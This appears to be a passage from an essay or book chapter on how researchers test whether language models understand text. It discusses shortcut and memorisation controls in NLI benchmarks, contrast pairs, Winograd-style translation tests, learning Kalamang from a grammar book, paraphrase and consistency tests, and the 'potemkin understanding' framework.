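A model may also have read the test during training, perhaps with the answers. It could then succeed by recalling those answers, even if the wording contained no clues to them. NLI systems keep much of their accuracy on MultiNLI even when researchers delete all the nouns from both sentences, although people find many of the resulting items difficult or impossible. A model might recognise the damaged item from its training data, or it might use clues in the remaining words. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or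 Memorisation?*, tried to separate these two explanations.

To compare models of different ability, they calculated how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived the deletion:

**share retained = (score after − chance) / (score before − chance)**

A model whose accuracy drops from 90 to 70 per cent on a three-way task, where chance is 33.3 per cent, has kept about 65 per cent (36.7/56.7) of its advantage over chance.

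Seven language models that answered directly kept between 36 and 70 per cent on MultiNLI, but only 14 to 29 per cent on ANLI, a dataset whose writers had tried to fool strong models. An eighth model, which reasoned before answering, kept about as much on ANLI as on MultiNLI. Memorisation does not seem to explain the difference. The developers of the OLMo models publish their training data, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis could search it for the test items. They found over 70 per cent of the premises from two of ANLI's three parts, but only 21 per cent of those from MultiNLI. On both datasets, items whose premise appeared in the training data lost about as much accuracy as the rest. But the search could only find exact matches and rarely found a hypothesis, so it gives little evidence of whether a model had seen complete items.

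Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's best evidence comes from 368 new items based on Wikipedia text from after 1 September 2026, which none of the models could have seen. Some items imitated MultiNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known clues. When the nouns were deleted, all eight models kept more of their advantage on the imitations (50 to 75 per cent) than on the other items (37 to 57 per cent). When everything except the nouns and verbs was deleted, which removed words like "not" and "never", all seven models tested kept less of their advantage on the imitations than on the other items. The models were evidently using the clues. However, the sample is small, and a single volunteer checked most of the items.

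These results concern damaged items, so memorisation may still raise scores on intact ones. Testing on new items protects against memorisation but not against shortcuts, since the imitations still contained MultiNLI's clues even though they were new.

### Four controls

The studies so far have altered tests in several ways to see what the scores depend on. Each method can rule out some rival explanations but not others.

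| Control | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Withhold part of the input | If the score falls to chance, the rest of the input was not enough by itself | Shortcuts that need both parts, such as word overlap |
| Scramble the input, or delete some types of word | If the score falls, the model was not relying only on what survived | Whether the model lost information or just handles odd text badly |
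| Replace part of the input with something irrelevant or misleading | If the output changes to fit the replacement, the model was not ignoring that part | If the output stays the same, whether the model ignored the replacement or sensibly disregarded it |
| Build contrast pairs, which differ slightly in wording but require different outputs | Any rule that gives both members of a pair the same output | Rules that respond to the changed words in some simple way |

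Removing information from the input can make a model look more dependent on that information than it is. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed the nouns from MultiNLI, one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave the same answer to 87 per cent of the items. Measured by raw accuracy, it kept 22 per cent of its advantage over guessing, but this rose to 49 per cent after they corrected for its general preference for that answer.

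In the best-known replacement study, *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) taught models natural language inference from a few examples, each with text between the premise and the hypothesis. In some versions the text was a proper instruction, such as "Are we justified in saying that". In others it was irrelevant, such as a remark that soup stock gets too strong if bonito flakes boil for more than a few seconds. Every model they tested learned as fast with the irrelevant text as with the proper instruction.

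Webson and Pavlick found that GPT-3 did about as well with misleading instructions as with proper ones. T0, a smaller model, learned as well as it did with proper instructions when asked whether the premise could be paraphrased as the hypothesis, but did worse when asked whether the premise was sports news. They took these results as reason to doubt that models use instructions the way people do.

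In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023) tested the earlier assumption that people would do badly with irrelevant instructions, using several hundred crowd workers, and found it was wrong. Given two sentences with an irrelevant remark between them, people mostly did natural language inference (NLI) anyway, about as accurately as the models. Success with irrelevant instructions therefore doesn't show that a model fails to understand instructions.

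Misleading instructions did separate people from most of the models, because Webson and colleagues chose items on which the instructed task and NLI had opposite answers. One premise said that a male rabbit is called a buck and a female rabbit a doe. The hypothesis was that a female rabbit is called a buck, and the instruction asked whether the two contained many similar words. The answer to that question is yes, but the NLI answer is no. People generally followed the instruction. T0++ and Flan-T5, and to a lesser extent GPT-3.5, tended to do NLI regardless. GPT-4 was closer to the human pattern, though its results varied widely from one instruction to another. The newest model tested was the June 2023 version of GPT-4, so the study doesn't show whether models from 2025 and 2026 still make this mistake.

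### Scoring by the pair

Contrast pairs are most informative when a model gets credit only for answering both members correctly. For example, the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" follows from the premise "The judge was paid by the actor", but not from "The actor was paid by the judge". A model that relies on word overlap answers "entailment" both times.

Suppose a test has 100 items in which all the words of the hypothesis appear in the premise, and 89 of them are entailments, roughly the proportion McCoy and colleagues found in MultiNLI's training data. The word-overlap rule answers "entailment" every time, so it scores 89 per cent. Now someone writes a partner for each item, with the words rearranged so that the answer is the opposite. The rule gets exactly one item in each pair right, so it scores 50 per cent on the 200 items and zero on the 100 pairs, if a pair counts only when both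 answers are right.

On the passive sentences in HANS, BERT got all the entailed pairs right and all the others wrong. An average can hide such a pattern. In *UNMASK* (2026), a BERT model with ordinary training got nearly all the entailed pairs in HANS right, but fewer than 10 per cent of each type of non-entailed pair. Its overall score was 52 per cent, which could be mistaken for guessing.

Scoring by the pair also helps when a model uses a shortcut only some of the time. Suppose it reads 60 of the 100 pairs properly and follows the word-overlap rule on the other 40. It gets 120 + 40 = 160 of the 200 items right, or 80 per cent, but only 60 per cent of the pairs. Guessing at random on each item would get 25 per cent of the pairs.

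A perfect score on the pairs doesn't rule out every other explanation. For example, the model could be following a rule that whoever comes after "by" is the payer. A tester also needs to reword the inputs without changing their meaning and check that the output stays the same.

### Does success on partial input show that the model ignores the rest?

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) summarises a 2022 argument by Neha Srikanth and Rachel Rudinger that a model can do well on partial input and still be competent at the full task. Srikanth and Rudinger were disputing a common reading of the hypothesis-only results, that NLI systems do not really do inference.

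A partial-input test shows what a model can do without the missing part of the input. It doesn't show that the model would ignore that part if it had it. For example, one SNLI hypothesis says that a woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. People who had to guess the label without seeing the premise might well pick "contradiction" because of the "not", but they could still use the premise if they had it. Succeeding without the missing part may even involve some skill. Balepur and colleagues found that models given only the answer choices of a multiple-choice question sometimes worked out what the question must have been.

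Evidence suggests that current models can do the full task. The models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested scored between 93 and 98 per cent on the new items without the usual clues when no words were removed. However, a model that can use the premise may not do so every time. The film-review classifier could judge most reviews correctly, but an actor's name still changed many of its answers.

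A tester can check whether a model used the premise on a particular item by changing the premise and keeping the hypothesis. In one SNLI item, the premise says a woman is selling bamboo sticks, so the hypothesis that she is "not taking money" is a contradiction. If the new premise says she is giving the sticks away for free, the right answer becomes "entailment". A model that still answers "contradiction" is probably relying on the word "not". If its answer changes, it used the premise, even if it could have guessed the original answer from the hypothesis alone.

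The partial-input score still affects how strong the evidence from a high score on the full task is. The best SNLI system that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 87 per cent. That is 52 points higher than always giving the most common label would score, but only about 20 points higher than a classifier that was not given the premise.

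## What does a correct translation show?

In German, "The hostess gave John a menu" is "Die Empfangsdame gab John eine Speisekarte". The words match and are in the same order, so a program could translate the sentence with little more than a dictionary. It wouldn't have to work out who gave the menu to whom, because keeping the word order keeps the roles. A correct translation of this sentence is therefore little evidence that the program understood it, since word-by-word replacement would produce the same result.

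Replacement works best between languages with similar vocabularies. *ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Interlingua, an artificial language that borrows its words from natural ones: "Tote le esseres human nasce libere e equal in dignitate e in derectos." Many English speakers could translate this without studying Interlingua. They might also recognise it from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which a model has probably seen in many languages. Jeong and colleagues tested twelve models on 21 artificial languages. The ten with public weights averaged 35.2 points out of 100 when translating into English from languages with borrowed words, and 14.5 from languages with invented words.

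Replacing words one at a time can score as well as a language model, even when the vocabulary is unfamiliar. In *Reasoning over Grammar*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on Chintang, which has about 5,000 speakers in Nepal. For each sentence, the models received dictionary entries for its words and the grammar rules that applied. For comparison, a simple program replaced each word with its first dictionary meaning and kept the original word order. Another language model rated every translation from 0 to 100 against a reference. The program averaged 35, and five of the six language models scored lower.

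A correct translation of a long text is better evidence of understanding than a correct translation of a single sentence, because a long text will probably contain a problem that cannot be solved with a dictionary. Testers can also write sentences that contain such problems on purpose.

### Information that the source leaves out

English uses "they" for any group, but French uses "ils" for men or mixed groups and "elles" for groups of women. *Winograd Schemas and Machine Translation* (Davis, 2016) uses this difference to write test sentences for translators. In one example, Fred and George knock on Jane and Susan's door. If "they did not answer", "they" must be Jane and Susan, so the French pronoun is "elles". If "they did not get an answer", "they" must be Fred and George, so it is "ils". To choose correctly, a translator has to know that people who knock want an answer and that the people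 inside give it.

Such a pair is called a Winograd schema. The two sentences differ in a word or short phrase that changes what a pronoun refers to, and simple word associations should not be enough to identify the referent. The schema is named after Terry Winograd, who also used translation into French to explain why such sentences matter in his 1970 thesis. In his example, city councilmen refuse some women a permit for a demonstration because "they" fear violence or, in the other version, because "they" advocate it.

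Davis suggests writing some schemas in both directions, so that they don't imply anything about men and women. This also helps to defeat simple rules:

| Sentence | Correct pronoun | Rule: always "ils" | Rule: the people mentioned last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fred and George knocked at Jane and Susan's door, but they did not answer. | elles | Wrong | Right |
| Fred and George knocked at Jane and Susan's door, but they did not get an answer. | ils | Right | Wrong |
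| Jane and Susan knocked at Fred and George's door, but they did not answer. | ils | Right | Right |
| Jane and Susan knocked at Fred and George's door, but they did not get an answer. | elles | Wrong | Wrong |

Each rule gets only one sentence right in each pair. A more complex rule, which links "answer" to the people at home and "get an answer" to the visitors, would get all four sentences right. To check that a model isn't using this rule, a tester could end the sentence with "but they were out" or "but they had the wrong address" instead.

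In July 2016, Davis tested Google, Bing and Yandex on "The girls sang a song and they danced". All three translated "they" into French as the masculine "ils", though the girls were the only people in the sentence. He could not construct any English sentence that they translated with a feminine plural pronoun. In Spanish and Italian, Google left the pronoun out, as those languages allow, so it did not have to choose a gender for it.

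Translation tests can use objects as well as people, because German and French nouns have genders. Wino-X, a test that Denis Emelin and Rico Sennrich published in 2021, includes a sentence about a shovel, which is feminine in German, and a rake, which is masculine. The translator has to decide which of them "it" refers to before choosing between "sie" and "er". According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), the translation systems of the time did badly on Wino-X and tended to choose masculine forms.

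In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) had three models translate sentences about people's jobs into Italian. In one sentence, an analyst consults a librarian "because she knows a lot about books", so "the librarian" should be translated as "la bibliotecaria". If "she" is changed to "he", the translation should be "il bibliotecario".

| Model | Sentences with the right gender | Pairs with both right |
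|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 49% | 13% |
| TowerBase | 47% | 12% |
| TowerInstruct | 59% | 37% |

The two Tower models are Llama 2 models trained further for translation. All three models are small and old, so the figures may not apply to current leading models. Manna and colleagues also show two mistakes ChatGPT made in September 2025. It translated "housekeeper" as female despite the pronoun "he", and "farmer" as male despite "she". Two chosen examples don't show how often ChatGPT makes such mistakes.

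A correct pair shows that the pronoun affected the translation, but not that the model worked out whom the pronoun referred to. Because "she" is the only word in the sentence that indicates gender, a model that made every job title match the pronoun's gender would also get the pair right. Davis's sentences avoid this weakness by mentioning both men and women.

Ataee, Huart and Popescu-Belis (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Improves Context-Aware Translation with Large Language Models*, tested agreement between sentences. In one example, an English sentence mentions a river, and the next says how good it feels to see "it". The French pronoun must be "la" if the first sentence translates "river" as "rivière", which is feminine, and "le" if it uses "fleuve", which is masculine. GPT-4o picked the better of two translations 90 per cent of the time with a plain prompt and 97 per cent with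 instructions to reason step by step. However, it only had to choose between finished translations, and in this example "it" could only mean the river.

### Words with more than one sense

A French translator should render "bat" as "chauve-souris" (the animal) in "The bat flew out of the cave" and as "batte" (the equipment) in "The bat flew out of his hand". A model could get both right by association, since "cave" often appears near mentions of the animal and "hand" near mentions of the equipment. "A bat was asleep in the baseball team's changing room" is a better test because "baseball" suggests the wrong sense.

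*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) found that the leading models now choose the sense of an English word so accurately that errors in the answer key determine their ranking. The team changed 211 answers in an existing test and removed another 56. However, the models chose from a list of dictionary senses, which a translator doesn't usually have.

The translator's problem is much harder with Toki Pona, an artificial language with only about 130 words. Each word has many meanings, so anyone translating into English has to decide which one the writer meant. In the tests by Jeong and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash averaged 34.5 when translating from Toki Pona and 52.1 when translating into it. For most of the other languages, models did better translating into English. The two Toki Pona scores aren't strictly comparable, because a translation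 into a language with so few words has fewer ways to differ from the reference.

Models also make simpler mistakes when translating rare languages. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) describes a model that translated "zarcladur", the word for June in the Romansh dialect Tuatschin, as "weeder". The word comes from a verb meaning "to weed", so the model apparently translated its parts.

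### How chrF++ scores a translation

Checking one pronoun is easy, but a whole sentence may have many correct translations. Researchers therefore often use an automatic score that compares a translation's wording with that of a reference translation. Jeong and colleagues used a common one, chrF++.

The calculation starts with every run of one to six characters, ignoring spaces, and every run of one or two words. For each of these eight lengths, precision is the share of the translation's runs that also occur in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's runs that also occur in the translation. If *P* is the average precision and *R* the average recall, then

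**chrF++ = 100 × 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)**

An identical translation scores 100. Suppose the reference is "Mary gave John a menu":

| Translation | *P* | *R* | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| John gave Mary a menu | 0.51 | 0.51 | 51 |
| John got his menu from Mary | 0.25 | 0.32 | 30 |

The translation that reverses the roles gets a much higher chrF++ score than the correct one because it reuses the words of the reference. Over a whole test, chrF++ gives a rough idea of quality, since most bad translations also contain the wrong words. But it is a poor measure of whether a model identified who did what.

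### Learning Kalamang from a book

Kalamang is a language spoken in Indonesian Papua with almost no presence on the web, so models are unlikely to have learned it in training. In *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book*, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave models a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and several hundred translated sentences, and asked them to translate new ones. *Testing the Limits of Machine Translation from One Book* (2025) reports that they scored 45.8 when translating into Kalamang, measured on chrF, an older version of chrF++ that doesn't count matching runs of words. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro later scored 59.1 with the whole grammar in its prompt, higher than a person who had used the same materials. These results seemed to show that models could learn a language by reading about it.

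The input includes the book as well as the sentence to be translated. If a model translates well because it understood the book's explanations, its translations should get worse without them. Aycock, Stap and colleagues tested this in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) by separating the explanations from the example sentences. Many of the examples come with a gloss, a word-by-word analysis. In an example about a dog eating a fish, the gloss identifies "bal" as "dog" and "sor" as "fish", and labels the ending "=at" as marking the object.

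The team tested Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheaper model than Pro, on 100 sentences in each direction. These are its chrF++ scores:

| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens | Into Kalamang | Into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Kalamang | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations alone | 81,000 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Word list alone | 9,000 | 29.1 | 27.9 |
| Parallel examples from the book | 18,000 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
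| Those examples set out with glosses | 23,000 | 33.7 | 32.8 |
| Whole book | 100,000 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Aycock and colleagues concluded that the model learned almost entirely from the examples. It scored only 0.7 points higher translating into Kalamang with the whole book than with the glossed examples. Translating into English, it scored slightly lower with the whole book than with the parallel examples. Scores rose with the share of the test vocabulary that appeared in the prompt, and this was enough to account for the small gains from adding explanations. A much smaller translation model, trained on the book's sentence pairs without any explanations, scored 34.2 translating into Kalamang.

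On the other hand, explanations alone doubled the score for translation into Kalamang, so the model must have got something from them. It may have got only vocabulary, since explanations of a language mention many of its words. A program that looked up each word in a dictionary, without a language model, scored 18.9. The model also scored higher with the word list alone than with the explanations alone, although the list was a ninth as long.

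The comparison with glossed examples doesn't separate grammar from vocabulary either, because a gloss contains both. Translations into Kalamang scored 26.6 when the sentence pairs had no glosses, 7 points lower than with glosses. The explanations may have added little because the glosses already supplied the same grammar in a shorter form. But a gloss also translates each word, so the 7-point gain could again come from vocabulary.

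Aycock and colleagues also tested whether the model could tell a real Kalamang sentence from a copy with its words rearranged, a task that depends less on vocabulary. Although this task tests grammar, the model was up to 18 percentage points more accurate with examples than with the book's explanations. Adding a short summary of features such as word order to the examples raised accuracy by up to 3 points. This model could evidently use some grammatical information, but it got little from the book's prose.

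### Can models translate from rules?

*Evaluating In-Context Translation with Synchronous Context-Free Grammar Transduction* (Petty, Goe and Linzen, 2026) replaced Kalamang with artificial languages whose translations a computer can check exactly. The languages' grammars consist of paired rules. In an English-Japanese example, one rule puts the verb before its object in English and after it in Japanese. With a few word pairs, it turns "I open the box" into "watashi wa hako wo akemasu". The test languages had newly invented words, so no model could have seen them in training.

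GPT-5 received a grammar and a sentence, but no translated examples. It was almost perfect on the smallest grammars and shortest sentences. Accuracy fell sharply as the grammars grew towards several thousand rules, and also dropped for sentences longer than 20 words. Changing the word order had almost no effect, but accuracy depended on the script, and GPT-5 never got a whole sentence right in Hebrew letters with vowel marks. Its most common mistakes were choosing the wrong word, leaving a word out and copying a word from the source. Overlap scores such as chrF++ made the translations look considerably better than they were.

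So models can translate from rules without examples, at least on a small scale. This doesn't overturn the Kalamang result, because GPT-5 is a stronger model and the rules were in a compact formal notation. It also doesn't show that GPT-5 understood the sentences, which had no meaning to understand. The person in Searle's Chinese room could have done the same task. But GPT-5 did have to use the content of the grammar, which specified how words corresponded and what order to put them in.

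One condition came close to Davis's recipe. The source verbs had a single form, while the target verbs had different endings for "I", "she" and "they", so a translator had to find the subject to choose the ending. GPT-5 did worst in this condition. But Petty and colleagues accepted any of the endings, so its scores don't show whether it chose the right one.

For real languages, much of the difficulty may be in analysing the sentence. Pei and colleagues wrote a second set of prompts that applied the grammar rules step by step, stating how the words were related and leaving blanks for the meanings. The average rating of the largest model, Gemma 4 31B, rose from 43 to 65 on Chintang and from 60 to 63 on Xibe, a language of north-west China. But the analyses came from existing grammatical annotations. When the researchers trained smaller models to produce the analyses themselves, they learned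 the format but often got the structure wrong, and their translations improved much less consistently. Good translations with the ready-made analyses show that a model can combine word meanings once it has been given the structure, but finding that structure is a large part of understanding a sentence.

In *Reinforcement Learning Elicits Contextual Learning of Unseen Language Translation*, Šnajdr, Vamvas and colleagues (2026) tried to train models to make better use of reference material. They gave a small Qwen model dictionary entries, example sentences and grammar passages for several languages, and rewarded translations with high chrF scores. They then tested it on Kalamang, which they had left out of the training. The model scored 34.6 when translating into Kalamang, compared with 25.6 before training and 28.6 after ordinary training on correct translations.

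They also repeated the training and testing with parts of the material missing. The score was 33.2 without grammar passages, 27.3 without example sentences and 26.3 without the dictionary. Grammar again mattered least, but the reward was itself an overlap score, which gives a model little incentive to learn an ending that changes only a few letters, even if the ending shows whether the dog ate the fish or the fish ate the dog.

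Without any reference material, the trained model translated a Kalamang sentence as "Rustam sees and hears the sound". The sentence was about a man who wanted to bathe but felt cold. Someone who knew no Kalamang could not tell from the English that the translation was wrong.

### Instructions that conflict with familiar patterns

A model that only applies the rules it is given should do equally well whether those rules are common or rare in real languages. Taguchi and Sproat (2025), in *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs*, had models rewrite English sentences to fit invented grammars. A verb-first grammar, for example, would turn "the cat caught the fish" into "caught the cat the fish". Models did better with common grammatical patterns than with rare ones, which suggests that familiarity affected the results. Petty and colleagues found no such effect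 for word order alone, even with an order that fewer than 1 per cent of languages use.

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested models on instructions that conflicted with familiar patterns. They described unusual language rules to GPT-4o, OLMo, Llama and Qwen, and ran Qwen both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The prompts contained no sample answers, and the researchers collected 50 outputs per rule from each model.

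In one experiment, the researchers measured how much of a story consisted of letter pairs that are rare in English. The first prompt asked for an ordinary story. The second listed the rare pairs but still asked for ordinary English. The third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. The table gives the median share of rare pairs for three of the models, after the researchers removed text that wasn't part of the story.

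| Prompt | GPT-4o | OLMo | Qwen with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary story | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary story, with the pairs listed | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Story in the new language | 57% | 71% | 63% |

The models were therefore not just repeating whatever appeared in the prompt. Llama, which had not been trained to follow instructions, showed no reliable difference between the last two prompts.

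In another experiment, the models had to add an irrelevant second verb to each verb and mark it with "-qw". When the instructions also said that the two verbs should be unrelated in meaning, every model produced pairs of less similar verbs.

Some of the hardest tasks involved translating between invented systems. In one system, "-qw" marks the past, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In the other, "-jx" marks the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future. To translate the past tense from the first system to the second, a model must change "-qw" to "-jx" while following about fifteen such rules. All the models came closer to the correct answer than random strings did. A still harder task used an answer with no characters in common with the prompt, so copying could not help. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Qwen with reasoning had a median of 0.65, GPT-4o had 0.06, and OLMo and Llama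 had 0. Qwen with reasoning occasionally matched an answer exactly.

Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that surface patterns of word use cannot explain these results and that the models used abstractions based on meaning. They claim only that models sometimes do this, not that models do it reliably or understand language as people do. Beating random strings is weak evidence, but the exact matches and the story experiment make simple copying or word association unlikely, though it is less clear whether the models used the meaning of the rules.

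A model can change "-qw" to "-jx" without using what "past" means. It can find "past" next to "-qw" in one list, find "past" in the other list, and copy the ending beside it. This would work equally well if the labels were "red", "green" and "blue". The output would still depend on which endings correspond in the instructions, so the model could have understood that correspondence. But a correct translation would not show that the model had connected the endings with time.

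The verb task is harder to explain by matching labels, because a model needs some information about which verbs are related. It could get that information from how often the verbs appear together in text, and the instruction could lead it to avoid verbs that usually appear together.

Davis's recipe suggests a better test of tense. "Yesterday they cut the grass themselves" and "These days they cut the grass themselves" have the same verb form, but the invented language needs a different ending in each. Neither sentence contains the word "past" or "present", so a model would have to infer the time from the sentence to apply the rule. A tester could add "They cut the grass before we arrived" to check that the model wasn't just relying on "yesterday".

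## What does a good paraphrase or explanation show?

Paraphrasing is like translating within one language, and replacing words one at a time often works here too. A program with a thesaurus could turn "The hostess gave John a menu" into "The hostess handed John a menu".

A paraphrase can be weaker evidence than a translation. Anyone translating Davis's sentence about the knock at the door into French has to choose between "ils" and "elles", but someone paraphrasing it in English can write "they didn't respond" without deciding who "they" are. A tester can prevent this by asking for a paraphrase without pronouns, so that the model has to name Jane and Susan.

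### Same words, different meaning

In another common test, a model must judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. One widely used dataset has about 400,000 pairs of questions from Quora. Only about 1,000 of these pairs contain the same words in a different order, and 80 per cent of those are paraphrases. A model trained on the dataset can therefore do well by treating shared words as a sign of shared meaning.

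Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, built a test on which this shortcut fails. These are some of their examples:

| Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | Same meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| Flights from New York to Florida. | Flights from Florida to New York. | No |
| Can a bad person become good? | Can a good person become bad? | No |
| The team also toured in Australia in 1953. | In 1953, the team also toured in Australia. | Yes |

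A program made the pairs by swapping words of the same type, such as two place names, and keeping the results that a language model rated as natural. Swapping usually changes the meaning, so the researchers also translated sentences into German and back to get more pairs that were true paraphrases. Five people judged each new pair, and the researchers kept those on which at least four agreed.

After training on the Quora collection, BERT scored 90.5 per cent on ordinary Quora pairs but only 33.5 per cent on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31 per cent of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answered "same meaning" would have done almost as well. With about 12,000 PAWS pairs added to its training, BERT scored 85 per cent. A simpler model that used only single words and pairs of neighbouring words stayed at 30 per cent after the same training. BERT had evidently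 learned to use word order. However, McCoy and colleagues' experience with HANS is a reason to check for a new shortcut.

Recognising paraphrases remained difficult for some later models. *PARAPHRASUS* (2024) tested language models and smaller classifiers on pairs from ten domains, and none did well on every kind of pair. A passive verb alone sometimes misled Llama 3, whichever prompt the testers used. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, a thesis from 2026, reports that simple, local changes to a text can still make very capable models fail.

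Researchers who score paraphrases automatically face the same problem as with chrF++, since a good paraphrase may share few words with the reference. One alternative is to turn both texts into vectors and measure how closely the vectors align. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) did this with answers from four models. The answers were over 99 per cent similar to the reference summaries by this measure but shared very few words with them. The paper takes this as a sign that the models are good at paraphrasing. However, an NLI test found entailment in only 3 to 9 per cent of cases and classified most of the rest as neutral. The vectors may mostly have captured the topic, which is the same for flights from New York to Florida and flights from Florida to New York.

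### Asking the same question in different words

A consistency test rewords or translates a question and checks whether the model gives the same answer. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, only that the two versions mean the same thing. In 2021 Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave language models differently worded statements of the same facts to complete, and the completions were often inconsistent. In 2023 Xenia Ohmer, Elia Bruni and Dieuwke Hupkes had ChatGPT translate the test questions itself, so the versions were equivalent according to the model's own translation. Its answers still varied between languages.

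A test may be easier for a model that reworded the questions itself. In *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026), a test of scientific data analysis, models generally scored higher on questions they had reworded than on another model's versions. The paper suggests that models are better at resolving ambiguities they introduced.

Wording still affects model performance. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) cites Brittlebench, a study from the same year in which changes to the prompt that kept its meaning lowered the accuracy of leading models by up to 12 per cent.

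But a changed answer doesn't always mean the model misread one of the questions. Most models choose their words partly at random, so they may answer the same question differently if asked twice. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and picks the right one with probability 0.9 each time. Its answers to the same question asked twice will agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. If its answers to the original question and a reworded one also agree 82 per cent of the time, the rewording has made no difference. The tester therefore has to repeat the original question too, to measure how often the answers agree without any rewording.

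A model may also vary its response because the question allows several answers. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) addresses this by sampling many answers to each question and grouping them into positions that contradict one another. It concludes that some of the inconsistency others have reported in leading models may be due to ambiguity or indifference.

The wording of the answers also matters. In many multiple-choice tests, the tester calculates the probability the model assigns to the exact text of each option and counts the most probable option as its answer. A model may therefore lose marks because the right option uses an unfamiliar phrase. To measure this, Janeiro and colleagues trained one model on English text and another on a Spanish translation of the same text, so that both had access to the same facts. Each model had 1 billion parameters and was tested in its own language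 on a set of school science questions. The English model scored 71.6 per cent and the Spanish model 66.3 per cent. When they had to write out their answers instead, they scored 33.1 and 33.2 per cent.

The researchers then gave each option up to six phrasings and scored it by the most probable one. This reduced the differences between the English and Spanish models to below one percentage point across several tests. Rephrasing only the correct option raised the small models' accuracy by about 8 points, but that figure overstates the problem because an option with six phrasings has more chances to score well than an option with one. Giving every option the same number of phrasings avoids this bias.

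A reply that depends on meaning should not change when only the wording does. Consistency across rewordings is therefore necessary for claiming that a model understood its input, once the tester has allowed for randomness, ambiguity and the form of the answers. Rewordings that are much harder to read are an exception, because a model, like a person, might understand a plain sentence but misread a convoluted version of it.

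Consistency is not enough, because a model can be consistent without using the meaning. A program that always gives the same answer passes any test of rewording. So does a model that relies on a word that the rewording leaves unchanged, such as the actor's name in the film reviews. A model can also misread every version in the same way. The tester therefore also needs contrast pairs.

### When is an exam for people valid for a model?

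Teachers often ask students to explain something in their own words. A student who can explain what a haiku is can usually recognise one too, so the teacher doesn't need to test the student on every poem. But a language model's training data probably includes many definitions of a haiku, and the model could give a good one by recalling and rewording them.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) states formally what would justify treating a model like the student. Let *X* be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that gives each string a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations people can have, and *F*ₗ is the set language models can have.

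People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone might think, for example, that the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven. An examiner can therefore choose a few questions that nobody with such a misunderstanding would answer without a mistake. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of such questions a keystone. Formally, *F*ₕ is the set of ways people might interpret a concept, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. If *S* is a keystone, the only interpretation in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on every question in *S* is *f*\* itself.

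A small example shows how a model could pass anyway. Suppose people either understand haiku correctly or believe in the eight-syllable line:

| String | Correct interpretation | Person who believes in eight syllables | Possible model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The lines have 5, 7 and 5 syllables" | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "The lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A poem with lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables | 1 | 0 | 0 |
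| A poem with lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only people with the correct interpretation accept the first string, so for people it is a keystone by itself. The model also accepts it but gets both poems wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" says that a keystone is a valid test for models if *F*ₗ = *F*ₕ, but it is enough for *F*ₗ to be contained in *F*ₕ. Every interpretation a model can have is then also one that a person can have, so a model that passes the keystone must have the correct one, even if people have other misunderstandings that models never have. Containment is itself stricter than necessary for a particular keystone, because models could have misunderstandings of their own as long as each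 leads to a wrong answer on that keystone.

The framework treats understanding as all or nothing. If a model misjudges a single poem, then *f* differs from *f*\*, although people who understand haiku sometimes miscount syllables. The framework also assumes that a model has one interpretation, which may not be true if its answers depend on how a question is worded.

### Defining a concept and using it

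Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones, asking seven models to define 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then tested whether the models could also use the concepts they had defined correctly.

| Task | Example | Reported failure rate | Answers that were wrong |
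|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme) | 0.55 | 27.5% |
| Generate | Write an analogy about friendship that contains dialogue and the word "gravity" | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a part missing | 0.40 | 40% |

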